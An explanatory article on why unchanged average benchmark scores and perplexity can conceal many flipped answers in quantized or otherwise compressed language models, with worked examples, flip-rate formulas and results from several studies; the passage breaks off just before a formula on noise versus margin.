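# Why Average Benchmark Scores Can Hide Damaged Answers in Compressed Language Models

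## How language models are compressed and scored

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This distribution is written $p(x_\ell \mid x_{<\ell})$, where $x_\ell$ is the token at position $\ell$ and $x_{<\ell}$ is all the tokens before it. Software picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes through the network.

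A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, take up a lot of memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, Llama-3.1-70B, which has 70 billion weights, needs 140 GB, more than one 80 GB graphics processor can hold. At 4 bits it needs 35 GB and fits on one (*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, 2026). Engineers therefore often replace the original model with a compressed one, an approximation that costs less to run. They hope it will answer in the same way, and they usually check this by averaging its scores over a set of benchmarks. How much the average can show depends on what each kind of compression changes and how the average is calculated.

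### Rounding weights and removing them

Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits each. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*, give the simplest version, which rounds each number $x_i$ in a small group of weights $x$ to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. With $b$ bits per number:

$$Q(x_i, b) = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{x_i - \min(x)}{\max(x) - \min(x)}\,(2^b - 1)\right)$$

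Four bits allow $2^4 - 1 = 15$ steps between the smallest and the largest weight in the group. Suppose the group runs from −0.40 to 0.35, so that one step is 0.75/15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.13 lies 0.53 above the minimum, or 10.6 steps, which the file stores as the rounded integer 11. When the model runs, the software converts this back to −0.40 + 11 × 0.05 = 0.15, an error of 0.02. Eight bits allow 255 steps, and the same weight is restored as 0.1294.

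One extreme weight makes rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 3.35 instead of 0.35, a step would be 0.25, and rounding could change an ordinary weight by as much as 0.125. This is why practical methods work on small groups, often of 128 weights, and why some do more than round. GPTQ, which Kurtić and colleagues use for their integer formats, runs sample text through the model and adjusts the weights to offset the rounding error. Rounding also depends on the number format, since 8-bit integer (INT8) values are evenly spaced, while 8-bit floating-point (FP8) values are closer together near zero.

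Engineers can also quantize activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and output. This lets the processor multiply in low precision, which saves time as well as memory. Activations are harder to quantize than weights because some are up to 100 times larger than the average. In the shorthand of *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024), W4A8 means 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, compares 4-bit and 8-bit activations in its largest model, using 4-bit weights in both cases. The mean over three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations and by 0.07 with 8-bit activations, though each figure comes from a single run.

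Pruning deletes weights, in effect setting them to zero, either one at a time or in whole blocks. Layer removal takes out entire layers and passes the output of one layer straight to a later one. Both methods rely on the deleted parts having contributed little, whereas rounding relies on small errors in the weights being tolerable. Kurtić and colleagues mention pruning as one of several ways to speed up models and call quantization the most widely used.

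### The KV cache

A model's memory of the text in front of it is a separate target for compression. In each layer the network computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the layer forms a third list, the query $q$, from the current token, compares it with the key $k_t$ of each token so far, and mixes the values $v_t$ in proportion to the match:

$$y = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{D}}\right)$$

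Here $D$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change between steps, so the software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them.

Every token adds a key and a value in every layer, so the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of requests handled at once. *Rethinking Key-Value Cache Compression Techniques for Large Language Model Serving* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model serving 512 prompts of 2,048 tokens each. The weights occupy 130 GB (the same 140 GB as above, counted in binary units) and the cache another 512 GB. The cache figure looks high, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, lists 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each for this model, which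 works out at about 320 GB for the same batch. By either estimate, the cache is more than twice the size of the weights. In a smaller model, a single long input can also make the cache larger than the weights. In the 7-billion-weight version of *K2-Horizon*, one text of 512K tokens fills 72 GiB of cache, while the weights take up 17 GiB.

The two main ways to shrink the key-value cache are quantization and eviction. Cache quantization applies the rounding formula to the keys and values. Eviction deletes the entries of tokens that a scoring rule ranks as unimportant, usually based on how much attention each token has received so far.

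Quantization shifts every $k_t$ and $v_t$ in the sum above a little but keeps every token, whereas eviction drops some tokens' terms and leaves the remaining entries exact. *AnchorKV* (Khalaf, Shamshoum et al., 2026) explains that this difference matters because tokens are scored before anyone knows which later queries will read the cache. For example, a user might paste in a long contract, ask when it ends, and then ask where to send notice. If the address drew little attention during the first question, eviction may already have deleted it, and it can't be recovered from the cache. A quantized cache would still hold the address, with small errors in its keys and values.

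Eviction still has advantages. Khalaf and colleagues, who propose a rival method that keeps every token, found that the quantizer they tested achieved less than a fivefold reduction, because accuracy falls as entries approach one or two bits. They ran eviction at tenfold and twentyfold reductions. They also acknowledge that a badly reconstructed key can receive attention that the exact key would not have received. Eviction avoids this error by removing the token.

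### From single answers to an average

A benchmark is a fixed set of examples with a rule for scoring each answer. Often the score is 1 or 0. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the final number is right or wrong; on HumanEval, a coding test, the program passes its tests or fails them. Where many answers are acceptable, the score is graded. ROUGE, for instance, measures the overlap in words between an answer and a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean over the examples gives the task score, and the mean over the tasks gives the benchmark average. For $T$ tasks with $n_d$ examples in task $d$:

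$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{d=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d} s_{d,i}\right)$$

A plain average gives each task the same weight, whatever its size. Li and colleagues list 817 questions for TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, and 14,079 for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In a plain average of the two, one TruthfulQA answer counts about 17 times as much as one MMLU answer. *Replay the Curvature* (2026) instead weights tasks by their number of questions, so the largest sets have the most influence. Both kinds of average are often reported as "recovery", the compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's. A recovery above 100% means the compressed model scored higher.

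Perplexity needs no questions at all. It measures how well a model predicts existing text, commonly a collection of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\log p(x_\ell \mid x_{<\ell})\right)$$

A perplexity of 11 means the model predicts the next token, on average, as well as an even guess among 11 tokens would, so lower is better. In a 4-bit release from the *K2-Horizon* family, perplexity rose from 11.368 to 11.508, or 1.2%. Results tables such as those in *ARCQuant* (2026) print perplexity next to average accuracy, but perplexity is also an average, taken over tokens. If one token in every thousand became a hundred times less likely and the rest stayed the same, perplexity would rise by less than half a percent.

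### What comparisons of averages have found

The most thorough example of this practice is a study by Kurtić and colleagues, who ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the three sizes of Llama-3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They compared each original model with three quantized versions. FP8 and INT8 use 8 bits for both weights and activations, while INT4 uses 4 bits for weights and keeps activations at 16 bits. The tests included versions 1 and 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmarks. Version 2 is harder, and its scoring subtracts the points a model would be expected to earn by guessing.

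| Model | Leaderboard | Original | FP8 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | V1 | 74.06 | 73.55 | 74.29 | 73.11 |
| 8B | V2 | 27.6 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 |
| 70B | V1 | 84.40 | 84.16 | 84.29 | 84.00 |
| 70B | V2 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| 405B | V1 | 86.79 | 86.89 | 86.20 | 86.78 |
| 405B | V2 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

They conclude that FP8 is essentially lossless and that INT8 lowers scores by 1 to 3% per task on average. The INT8 loss appears mainly on the harder leaderboard at the two larger sizes; the small INT8 model scored slightly above its original. On coding problems, the 4-bit models kept 98.9% of the original scores. On RULER, a set of synthetic tasks with inputs of up to 128K tokens, every format kept about 98% or more at the two sizes they had the resources to run. Compression also let the 405B model run on 4 processors instead of 16.

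Results like these show that compressed models get nearly the same share of questions right when the questions resemble those in the tests, so someone choosing a format can rule out a broad loss of ability. Previous work had put the INT8 version of the 405B model 10 points behind FP8 on the second leaderboard. Kurtić and colleagues cut the gap to 0.7 points by tuning the quantization properly, which showed that much of the earlier loss had come from careless compression.

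Developers still report their own models this way. In *K2-Horizon*, the FP8 version of the 32-billion-weight model averages 89.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 89.5 for the original. The report calls the format "close to lossless". *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a mean change of +0.0006 over 32 benchmarks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

An average that barely changes can hide a larger loss on a single task. The INT8 version of the 405B model kept 98.3% of its average on the harder leaderboard but only 91.9% of its score on difficult competition mathematics. Some of this scatter is noise, and ratios mean little where the original model barely beats guessing. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the small FP8 model scored 156% of the original's result. But a gap can also appear on tasks where the original does well. *Inference for Reasoning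 Models* (2026) compared a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B with its original on 200 questions per task, repeated with five random seeds, and found a loss of 1.3 points on MMLU and 3.8 on GSM8K. It advises against approving a 4-bit model for mathematics or code just because its loss on a knowledge test is small.

A steady average also doesn't mean that the answers stayed the same, since gains and losses can cancel. Kurtić and colleagues compared answers from original models and from quantized versions whose averages had hardly changed, with each model always choosing its most probable token. The wording differed a good deal, with a ROUGE word overlap of about 0.7 for the two larger sizes and 0.62 for the smallest, where 1 would mean the same words. Similarity in meaning was much higher, above 0.9, so most of the rewording was probably harmless.

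The study did not test compression of the KV cache, and its findings for 8-bit weights and activations may not apply to it. *SplitZip* (2026) reports lower accuracy in all five configurations in which an FP8 cache replaced a 16-bit one, with drops of 1.5 to 14.3 points. This evidence is weak because the percentages are consistent with very small samples (58 and 56 correct answers out of 133 would produce the first pair of scores). Two or three questions may therefore account for most of the drops.

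When Meta's engineers prepared the 405B model for FP8, unusual tokens such as dates could produce very large activations, which stretched the rounding scale so far that many small values became zero. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the model then occasionally gave corrupted responses "even though the benchmark performance is strong". The engineers capped the scale and checked the result by comparing the distribution of quality scores, assigned by a separate model, over 100,000 responses produced in FP8 and the original format, instead of relying on benchmarks.

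## How an unchanged average can contain changed answers

Suppose an original and a compressed model both answer the same 1,000 questions, and both get 70% right. The compressed model has lost 60 answers that the original had right and gained 60 that the original had wrong. Sorting the questions by which model got them right gives this table:

| | Compressed right | Compressed wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
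| **Original right** | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| **Original wrong** | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

A benchmark report normally gives only the two totals of 700. These don't determine the four cells, because one number inside the table can still vary. Finding that number requires paired evaluation, which means keeping both models' answers and matching them question by question.

### Accuracy change and flip rate

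Write $n_{10}$ for the number of correct-to-wrong flips, $n_{01}$ for the number of wrong-to-correct flips, and $N$ for the number of questions. Then:

$$\text{accuracy change} = \frac{n_{01} - n_{10}}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{n_{01} + n_{10}}{N}$$

In the example, the accuracy change is (60 − 60)/1,000 = 0 and the flip rate is (60 + 60)/1,000 = 12%. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out that opposite changes cancel in the accuracy change, which is a difference, but not in the flip rate, which is a sum. Together, the two measures determine how many answers changed in each direction. If accuracy drops by 1 point and 9% of answers flip, then 5% went from correct to wrong and 4% from wrong to correct. The flip rate is never smaller than the size of the accuracy change, but it can be much larger.

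The example is close to a real result. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested an 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+ model on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Accuracy was 69.522% before and after, but 12.4% of answers flipped between right and wrong. On the 1,319 test questions, that works out to 82 correct answers lost and 82 gained. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, three ways of quantizing one Llama 2 model all left its accuracy unchanged to two decimal places, with flip rates of 3.8%, 4.9% and 6.1%. The next section explains why losses and gains are so close.

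The flip rate doesn't count cases where the compressed model replaced one wrong answer with another, as it may have done on some of the 240 questions that both models got wrong. Dutta and colleagues exclude these cases partly because two models rarely produce the same wrong text in free-form answers. On multiple-choice tests, they estimate that including them would raise flip rates by 20 to 40%, so a rate of 5% would become 6 to 7%.

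The 60 lost answers matter more to someone who has already built a product around the original model's answers, because 60 of the 700 cases that used to work, or 8.6%, now fail. A user with new questions of the same kind can still expect 70% of answers to be right.

### How far two models with equal scores can differ

The two accuracies do set limits on the share of questions right under both models. Call the accuracies $A_0$ and $A_q$ and the shared part $p$. The shared part can't be larger than either accuracy. The share right under at least one model is $A_0 + A_q - p$, and this can't exceed 1. Therefore:

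$$\max(0,\; A_0 + A_q - 1) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \min(A_0, A_q)$$

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proves these bounds and calls $p$ the "correctness agreement". When both models score 70%, $p$ can be anywhere from 40% to 70%. No answers have flipped if $p$ is 70%, while a $p$ of 40% means the compressed model has lost 300 correct answers and gained 300 others, a flip rate of 60%. The example's 64% is towards the upper end of the range. High scores leave less room for flips. If both models score 50%, every answer could have flipped, but if both score 95%, $p$ is at least 90% and at most 10% of answers can have flipped.

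Even unrelated models would agree on some questions by chance. Two independent models with 70% accuracy would both be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they would agree on 58%. The models in the example agree on 88%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) met the same problem in *Beyond accuracy*, which compares image-recognition networks with people and derives similar bounds. They corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences that divides the excess over chance agreement by the largest possible excess. Here kappa is (0.88 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.71, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

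Rababah and colleagues measured correctness agreement for four models at several bit widths. These are their results on ARC, a set of school science questions, in percent:

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original's accuracy | 74.1 | 59.4 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| Agreement at 8 bits | 57.3 | 51.0 | 67.8 | 62.0 |
| 6 bits | 56.9 | 51.1 | 68.2 | 62.4 |
| 5 bits | 57.1 | 50.9 | 67.9 | 62.5 |
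| 4 bits | 57.3 | 50.2 | 68.0 | 61.9 |
| 3 bits | 55.2 | 50.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| 2 bits | 50.2 | 47.5 | 65.3 | 59.3 |

Agreement barely changes between 8 and 4 bits, then falls at lower precision, most in the smallest model. Part of that fall comes from lower accuracy, because a model that gets fewer answers right has fewer correct answers that can match. From 8 to 2 bits, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy dropped by 8.6 points and its agreement by 7.1 points.

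The gap between the first row and the second is harder to trust. At 8 bits, Llama-3.2-3B scores 11 points below its original on ARC, while Vicuna scores 10 points above its own. The perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rises from 6.45 to 8.12 at 8 bits. The compressed copies were made with llama.cpp, and that program's documentation page, *Perplexity*, reports a rise of only 0.003 for the same format on the closely related Llama 3 8B. The most likely explanation is that the originals and the copies were scored with different prompts or software, which would itself cause flips. The comparison among bit widths is less affected by this problem.

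The same doubt applies to the study's most striking case. On Winogrande, where the model chooses between two readings of a pronoun, Vicuna scored 52% both before and after 6-bit quantization, but it answered only 29.4% of questions correctly both times. Another 22.6% went from right to wrong and 22.6% from wrong to right, a flip rate of 45%. But with two options, 52% is barely better than guessing, and two independent guessers with that accuracy would both be right on about 27% of questions. The case shows that equal scores can hide very different answers, but it is poor evidence of how much quantization changes a model that knows the answers.

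Correctness agreement is also easy to misread. Rababah and colleagues infer a flip rate of 31.8% from their highest value, 68.2% for Mistral-7B on ARC, but that 31.8% includes questions that both models got wrong. With accuracies of 80.8% and 71.0%, the table gives 12.6% lost, 2.8% gained and 16.4% wrong under both. The flip rate is the sum of the lost and gained answers, 15.4%.

### Cancelling between tasks

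Combining task scores into a benchmark average can hide changes a second time. If one of ten tasks falls by 20 points and the other nine gain 2 points each, the mean changes by (−20 + 9 × 2)/10 = −0.2 points, which most reports would describe as no loss. But at least 20% of the answers in the first task must have flipped, and at least 2% in each of the others, so the average flip rate is at least (20 + 9 × 2)/10 = 3.8%. Reporting the ten scores separately would reveal the damaged task, but not the flips that cancel within each task.

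Changes can cancel out across groups of people as well as across tasks. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 datasets that test for social bias. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, while the overall scores looked neutral. Changes in individual responses also cancelled out. On two datasets with fixed answer options, 13 to 14% of responses changed where the overall bias score had not changed significantly. A developer can therefore learn very little from the overall score about whether compression has made a model unfair to a particular group.

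### Cancelling between tokens

Perplexity has no right and wrong answers to flip, but it averages over tokens, and gains on some can make up for losses on others. Let $\varepsilon_\ell$ be the change that compression makes to the log-probability of the correct token at position $\ell$. Then:

$$\text{new perplexity} = \text{old perplexity} \times \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\varepsilon_\ell\right)$$

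Perplexity doesn't change if the increases and decreases in the tokens' log-probabilities balance. For example, a text of two tokens, each with probability 0.4, has a perplexity of 2.5. If compression raises the first probability to 0.8 and cuts the second to 0.2, the product is still 0.16 and the perplexity is still 2.5. But another token may now be the most likely at the second position, in which case the model would write something else.

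Dutta and colleagues measured these changes token by token for four quantization methods and found them roughly symmetric around zero. To show the effect such changes could have, they added random noise to the log-probabilities of a Llama 2 model. With the strongest noise, the share of tokens in the test text that the model would have picked fell from 61.3% to 21.5%, while the reported perplexity stayed at 5.70.

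This demonstration understates how much random noise raises perplexity in a working model. A model's probabilities have to sum to 1, and random noise on every token in the vocabulary pushes the sum above 1 on average. Software then has to scale all the probabilities down, including the correct token's, which raises perplexity. The reported perplexity can stay at 5.70 only if the calculation leaves out this scaling. With scaling, the mildest noise tested would have raised perplexity to about 7, judging by the reported KL divergence of 0.20 between the noisy and original distributions. When the noise is small, the rise is very small, because it grows roughly with the square of the noise.

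Measurements on real compressed models fit this weaker version of the argument. llama.cpp gives the change in the probability of the correct token for Llama 3 8B, over the WikiText-2 test set:

| | 6 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in perplexity | 0.3% | 2.8% | 56% |
| Mean change in probability (points) | −0.007 | −0.6 | −9.1 |
| Worst 1% of tokens: fell by at least | 6.8 | 19.6 | 87.2 |
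| Best 1% of tokens: rose by at least | 6.4 | 12.1 | 25.9 |
| Most probable token changed | 4.0% | 8.1% | 28.9% |

At 6 bits, the changes in token probability are nearly symmetric and their mean is almost zero, although one token's probability fell by 68 percentage points and another's rose by 54. The model's first choice changed at about one position in 25. The losses are clearly larger than the gains at 4 bits and far larger at 2 bits, so they no longer cancel out in the average. The documentation suggests using this asymmetry to tell whether quantization has only added noise or has made the model worse.

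Perplexity is therefore most useful for catching severe damage. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of heavily quantized small models, found that perplexity clearly identified the unusable models but could not rank the others by what they had lost. One model could no longer give 43.6% of rare-word definitions, twelve times the share for another model with about the same rise in perplexity.

### Equal mean losses with different tails

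Graded scores, such as the word-overlap measure ROUGE, add a question that right-or-wrong scores don't raise, namely how much each example lost. Here are two compressed models tested on the same 100 examples, with scores from 0 to 1:

| | Loss on each example | Mean loss | Share losing more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02 on all 100 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Model B | 0.40 on 5, none on 95 | 0.02 | 5% |

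Model A's answers are all very slightly worse, and few users would notice. Model B gives 95 users exactly what they had before and five users a much poorer answer. The mean can't tell the two apart. The last column can, and its general form for a threshold $\tau$ is:

$$\text{share}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : s_i^{\text{original}} - s_i^{\text{compressed}} > \tau\,\}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on example $i$ and # counts the examples that meet the condition. For right-or-wrong scores, any threshold from 0 up to but not including 1 gives the correct-to-wrong rate, so this measure extends one cell of the two-by-two table to graded scores.

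The choice of threshold affects the comparison. At 0.01, Model A looks far worse than Model B, with 100% of its examples exceeding the threshold compared with 5% of Model B's. The threshold should therefore reflect the smallest loss that a user would care about, and reporting results at several thresholds is safer.

If no example improves, the mean loss limits how many examples can get much worse. A mean loss of 0.02, for instance, allows at most 20% of examples to lose more than 0.1. That limit no longer holds if some examples improve, because their gains can offset the losses. If ten out of 100 examples lose 0.45 each, nearly half the scale, and the other 90 gain 0.05 each, the mean stays the same.

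### Three 8-bit copies on 307,900 decisions

One might expect flips to matter less on a very large test with gentle compression. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, provide such a case. Their models read a Chinese text and a question and choose among listed answers, for example which department should handle a complaint. They converted models of three sizes to 8 bits and compared every choice with the original's on a benchmark of 307,900 decisions. Of these, 304,822 have a single right answer and count towards accuracy:

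| Model size (weights) | Accuracy change (points) | Correct-to-wrong | Wrong-to-correct | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | +0.018 | 1,185 | 1,240 | 0.80% |
| 2 billion | −0.001 | 1,105 | 1,101 | 0.72% |
| 4 billion | +0.018 | 948 | 1,002 | 0.64% |

In the middle row, 2,206 decisions changed between right and wrong, but the net loss was only four correct answers. The flip rates are low, as one would hope at 8 bits, but at least 36 times the change in accuracy. Adding more questions doesn't remove this discrepancy, because a larger test measures the difference between the two cells more precisely while the flips continue to cancel.

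The weighting of an average can also make a few flips look like an improvement. The benchmark covers four domains, with 200,000 medical decisions but only 4,300 legal ones. When Yan and Guo weighted the domains equally, the 8-bit version of the 2-billion-weight model scored 0.15 points higher than the original. That gain came from 28 more correct legal decisions, even though accuracy over all decisions fell slightly.

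The 8-bit copies also ran on different software from the originals, which caused some of these flips. In a separate check of 1,200 decisions by the largest model, switching only the software and switching only the precision each changed the model's first choice in 0.83% of cases.

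## Why compression flips some answers and not others

In most of the results so far, compressed models gained almost as many correct answers as they lost. Dutta and colleagues showed in 2024 that this is the usual pattern for language models. They proposed that it occurs because compression mostly changes the answers the original model gave with the least confidence.

### Flips across six quantization methods

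Their main experiments used chat versions of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and of Yi, a family from the company 01.AI, with 6 and 34 billion. They quantized each model in up to six ways and ran seven tasks: MMLU, the easy and hard halves of ARC, PIQA, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), Winogrande and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). These are the ranges across the models on MMLU:

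| Method | Accuracy change (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit weights only | −0.01 to +0.15 | 0.3–1.4% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.55 to +0.05 | 2.5–4.2% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit (Llama 2 only) | −2.36 to −0.24 | 3.7–13.6% |
| AWQ, 4-bit weights | −1.00 to −0.15 | 4.1–7.7% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit weights | −1.71 to −0.14 | 4.3–9.4% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −2.07 to −0.78 | 5.7–10.9% |

Dutta and colleagues summarize their results as accuracy changes of 0 to 2% with flip rates of up to 13.6%. But the model with 13.6% flips, the smallest Llama 2 chat model under SmoothQuant, lost 2.36 points, which is outside that range. The base version of the same model is a better example of a small accuracy loss with many flips. Compressed with AWQ, it lost only 0.33 points on MMLU, with a reported flip rate of 13.4%. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights left nearly all answers unchanged.

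Other kinds of compression had the same effect. Removing the last layers of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 one after another barely changed its accuracy on MMLU at first, but flips rose almost in a straight line with the number of layers removed. Pruning more weights with a method called Wanda also increased flips steadily. All these models belong to the Llama 2 generation of 2023, so the exact rates may not hold for current models, but newer studies have found the same pattern.

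Researchers had counted changed answers before. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, traces the idea to 2016 work by Milani Fard and colleagues on "churn", the predictions that change when engineers retrain a model. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues asked which examples an image-recognition network forgets when compressed. In 2021, Xu and colleagues defined "label loyalty" as how often a compressed version of BERT, an earlier language model, gives the same label as the original. That year, Yan and colleagues studied "negative flips", examples that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proved that two models are less likely to disagree on an example as their confidence in it rises. Dutta and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for the answers that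 change under compression.

### Why losses and gains nearly match

The near-match between losses and gains is surprising because, on a question with four options, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can become right in only one way. Models also usually start with more right answers than wrong ones.

Llama-2-70B scored 63.2% on MMLU. Its 4-bit bitsandbytes copy gave a different answer to 8.1% of the questions, counting those where it swapped one wrong answer for another. If every answer had been equally likely to change, and to change to any other option, 5.1% of the questions would have gone from right to wrong and 1.0% from wrong to right. Accuracy would have fallen by about 4 points, but it fell by only 0.8.

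The explanation starts with what rounding does to a single question. Suppose the errors lower the model's score for option A by 0.06 in log-probability, raise B by 0.05 and C by 0.02, and lower D by 0.04. The software then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here is the effect of those errors on two questions:

| Option | Close question, before | After | Clear question, before | After |
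|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In both cases the errors shift the gap between A and B by 0.11 in log-probability. The gap was only 0.08 on the close question, so B overtakes A. On the clear question it was 2.7, so A stays ahead. Errors in the opposite direction would have widened the gap on the close question and left the answer unchanged. When B does overtake A, the model loses a right answer if A was right and gains one if B was right. If the right answer was C or D, the model replaces one wrong answer with another, and the score stays the same.

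Right answers tend to have wider margins. Dutta and colleagues measured the margin in probability between the two most probable options on MMLU. For Llama-2-70B, it averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, and all five models had wider margins when they were right. Wrong answers should therefore change more often, and they did. In the 4-bit copy, 5.0% of right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of wrong ones. Across the models and methods for which they report this split, wrong answers changed about 1.5 to 5 times as often as right ones.

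That still doesn't produce a balance if only a third of the changed wrong answers land on the right option. In fact about half of them did in this copy, judging by the published flip rates, and between 43% and 60% across the five models with the same 4-bit method. A model that knows something about a question but gets it wrong often has the right option in second place, where a small error can lift it to first. Adding the two effects one at a time shows how much each contributes for Llama-2-70B (in percent of all questions):

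| Assumption | Lost | Gained | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers equally likely to change, to any option | 5.1 | 1.0 | −4.1 |
| Measured rates of change, a third of changed wrong answers become right | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| Measured rates of change, half become right (the actual result) | 3.2 | 2.4 | −0.8 |

The two effects together explain most of the puzzle, but the compressed model still lost more right answers than it gained. On about 14,000 questions, it lost about 450 and gained about 340, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

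A simpler example also shows why the two numbers are close. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate, so that an option given 41% is right 41% of the time. On 100 questions like the close one above, A is right 41 times and B 38 times. If compression swaps A and B on all of them, the model loses 41 right answers, gains 38 and is wrong either way on the other 21. Each swap therefore loses an average of 0.03 right answers, which is the margin between the two options. Small errors can only swap options with small margins, where the original model's choice was only slightly more likely to be right than the alternative.

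Real models aren't this well calibrated, but the calculation helps interpret the measured results. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points when 8.1% of answers changed, an average loss of about 0.10 correct answers per change. It is as if the typical change had been between options whose probabilities differed by 10 percentage points.

### When the balance fails

Larger errors also swap options that were far apart, and those swaps lose many more right answers than they gain. If A has a probability of 0.70 and B has 0.15, then 100 swaps from A to B lose 70 right answers and gain 15. The gap between losses and gains should therefore widen as compression gets heavier. The MMLU results fit this. For every 100 right answers lost, the five 8-bit bitsandbytes copies gained 90 on average, while the 4-bit copies gained 71.

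When compression severely damages a model, the right answers it gains can't offset the ones it loses. SmoothQuant changed 36.4% of the larger Yi model's right answers and 55.2% of its wrong ones. The original had scored 74.9%, so the compressed copy lost right answers on 27% of all questions. It could have gained them on at most 14%, if every changed wrong answer had become right. In the extreme case, compression reduces a model to guessing. A model that used to get half of its four-option questions right would then lose right answers on 37.5% of all questions and gain them on 12.5%.

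Questions with only two options offer a cleaner test, because every changed wrong answer becomes right. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) ran such a test on reward models, which score answers so that software can pick the better one. The benchmark had 2,985 pairs of answers, and a model was right when it scored the better answer higher. A 4-bit copy of one small reward model, built on Llama-3.2-1B, got 60 pairs wrong that the original had got right, and 59 pairs right that the original had got wrong. Because the original had been right on 88% of pairs, these flips changed 2.3% of its right decisions and 17% of its wrong ones, a rate more than seven times as high.

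That result was also unusual. With GPTQ, the same model lost 200 right decisions and gained 74, and losses exceeded gains in all 24 combinations of model and 4-bit method in that set of experiments. The balance between losses and gains depends on the method as well as the number of bits.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found a similar contrast in a 27-billion-weight model that Cloudflare released for making decisions from a fixed list of options. They asked it 31,275 questions. With one 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, 436 answers went from correct to wrong and 430 from wrong to correct. With another, NVFP4, which also rounds activations to 4 bits, 762 went from correct to wrong and 560 from wrong to correct. The net loss was 6 correct answers with Q4_K_M and 202 with NVFP4, so flips that nearly cancel out in one 4-bit format may not in another.

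The argument so far has assumed that compression acts as random noise, with no preferred direction. Almeida Felicio tested that assumption on compressed and deliberately disturbed copies of open models. When the two most likely tokens were close, compression narrowed the gap between them rather than widened it 50.4% of the time in the median case, almost exactly the 50% expected by chance.

Blagojevich and Sunderland describe a 2026 study by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, which found that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion to their size. This seems to conflict with the previous finding, but both can be true because proportional shrinking hardly affects a margin that is already near zero. Shrinking can't change an answer by itself, since the leading option stays ahead however small its margin becomes. But it makes a confident answer easier for the noise to flip, which is likely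 to matter most when compression is heavy.

### Measuring the noise against the margin

Whether a margin is small or large depends on the size of the errors that compression adds. Llama-2-70B's margins on HellaSwag averaged 0.11 for right answers and 0.04 for wrong ones, far below its margins on MMLU. But its 4-bit copy flipped only 2.8% of HellaSwag answers, half the rate on MMLU. HellaSwag scoring compares the probabilities of whole continuations, while MMLU scoring compares those of single letters, and the errors evidently differ in scale between the two benchmarks, as the margins do.

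Shewale and colleagues put the noise and the margin into one formula. Let $m$ be the difference between the two scores in the original model, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the change that quantization makes to this difference. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, then:

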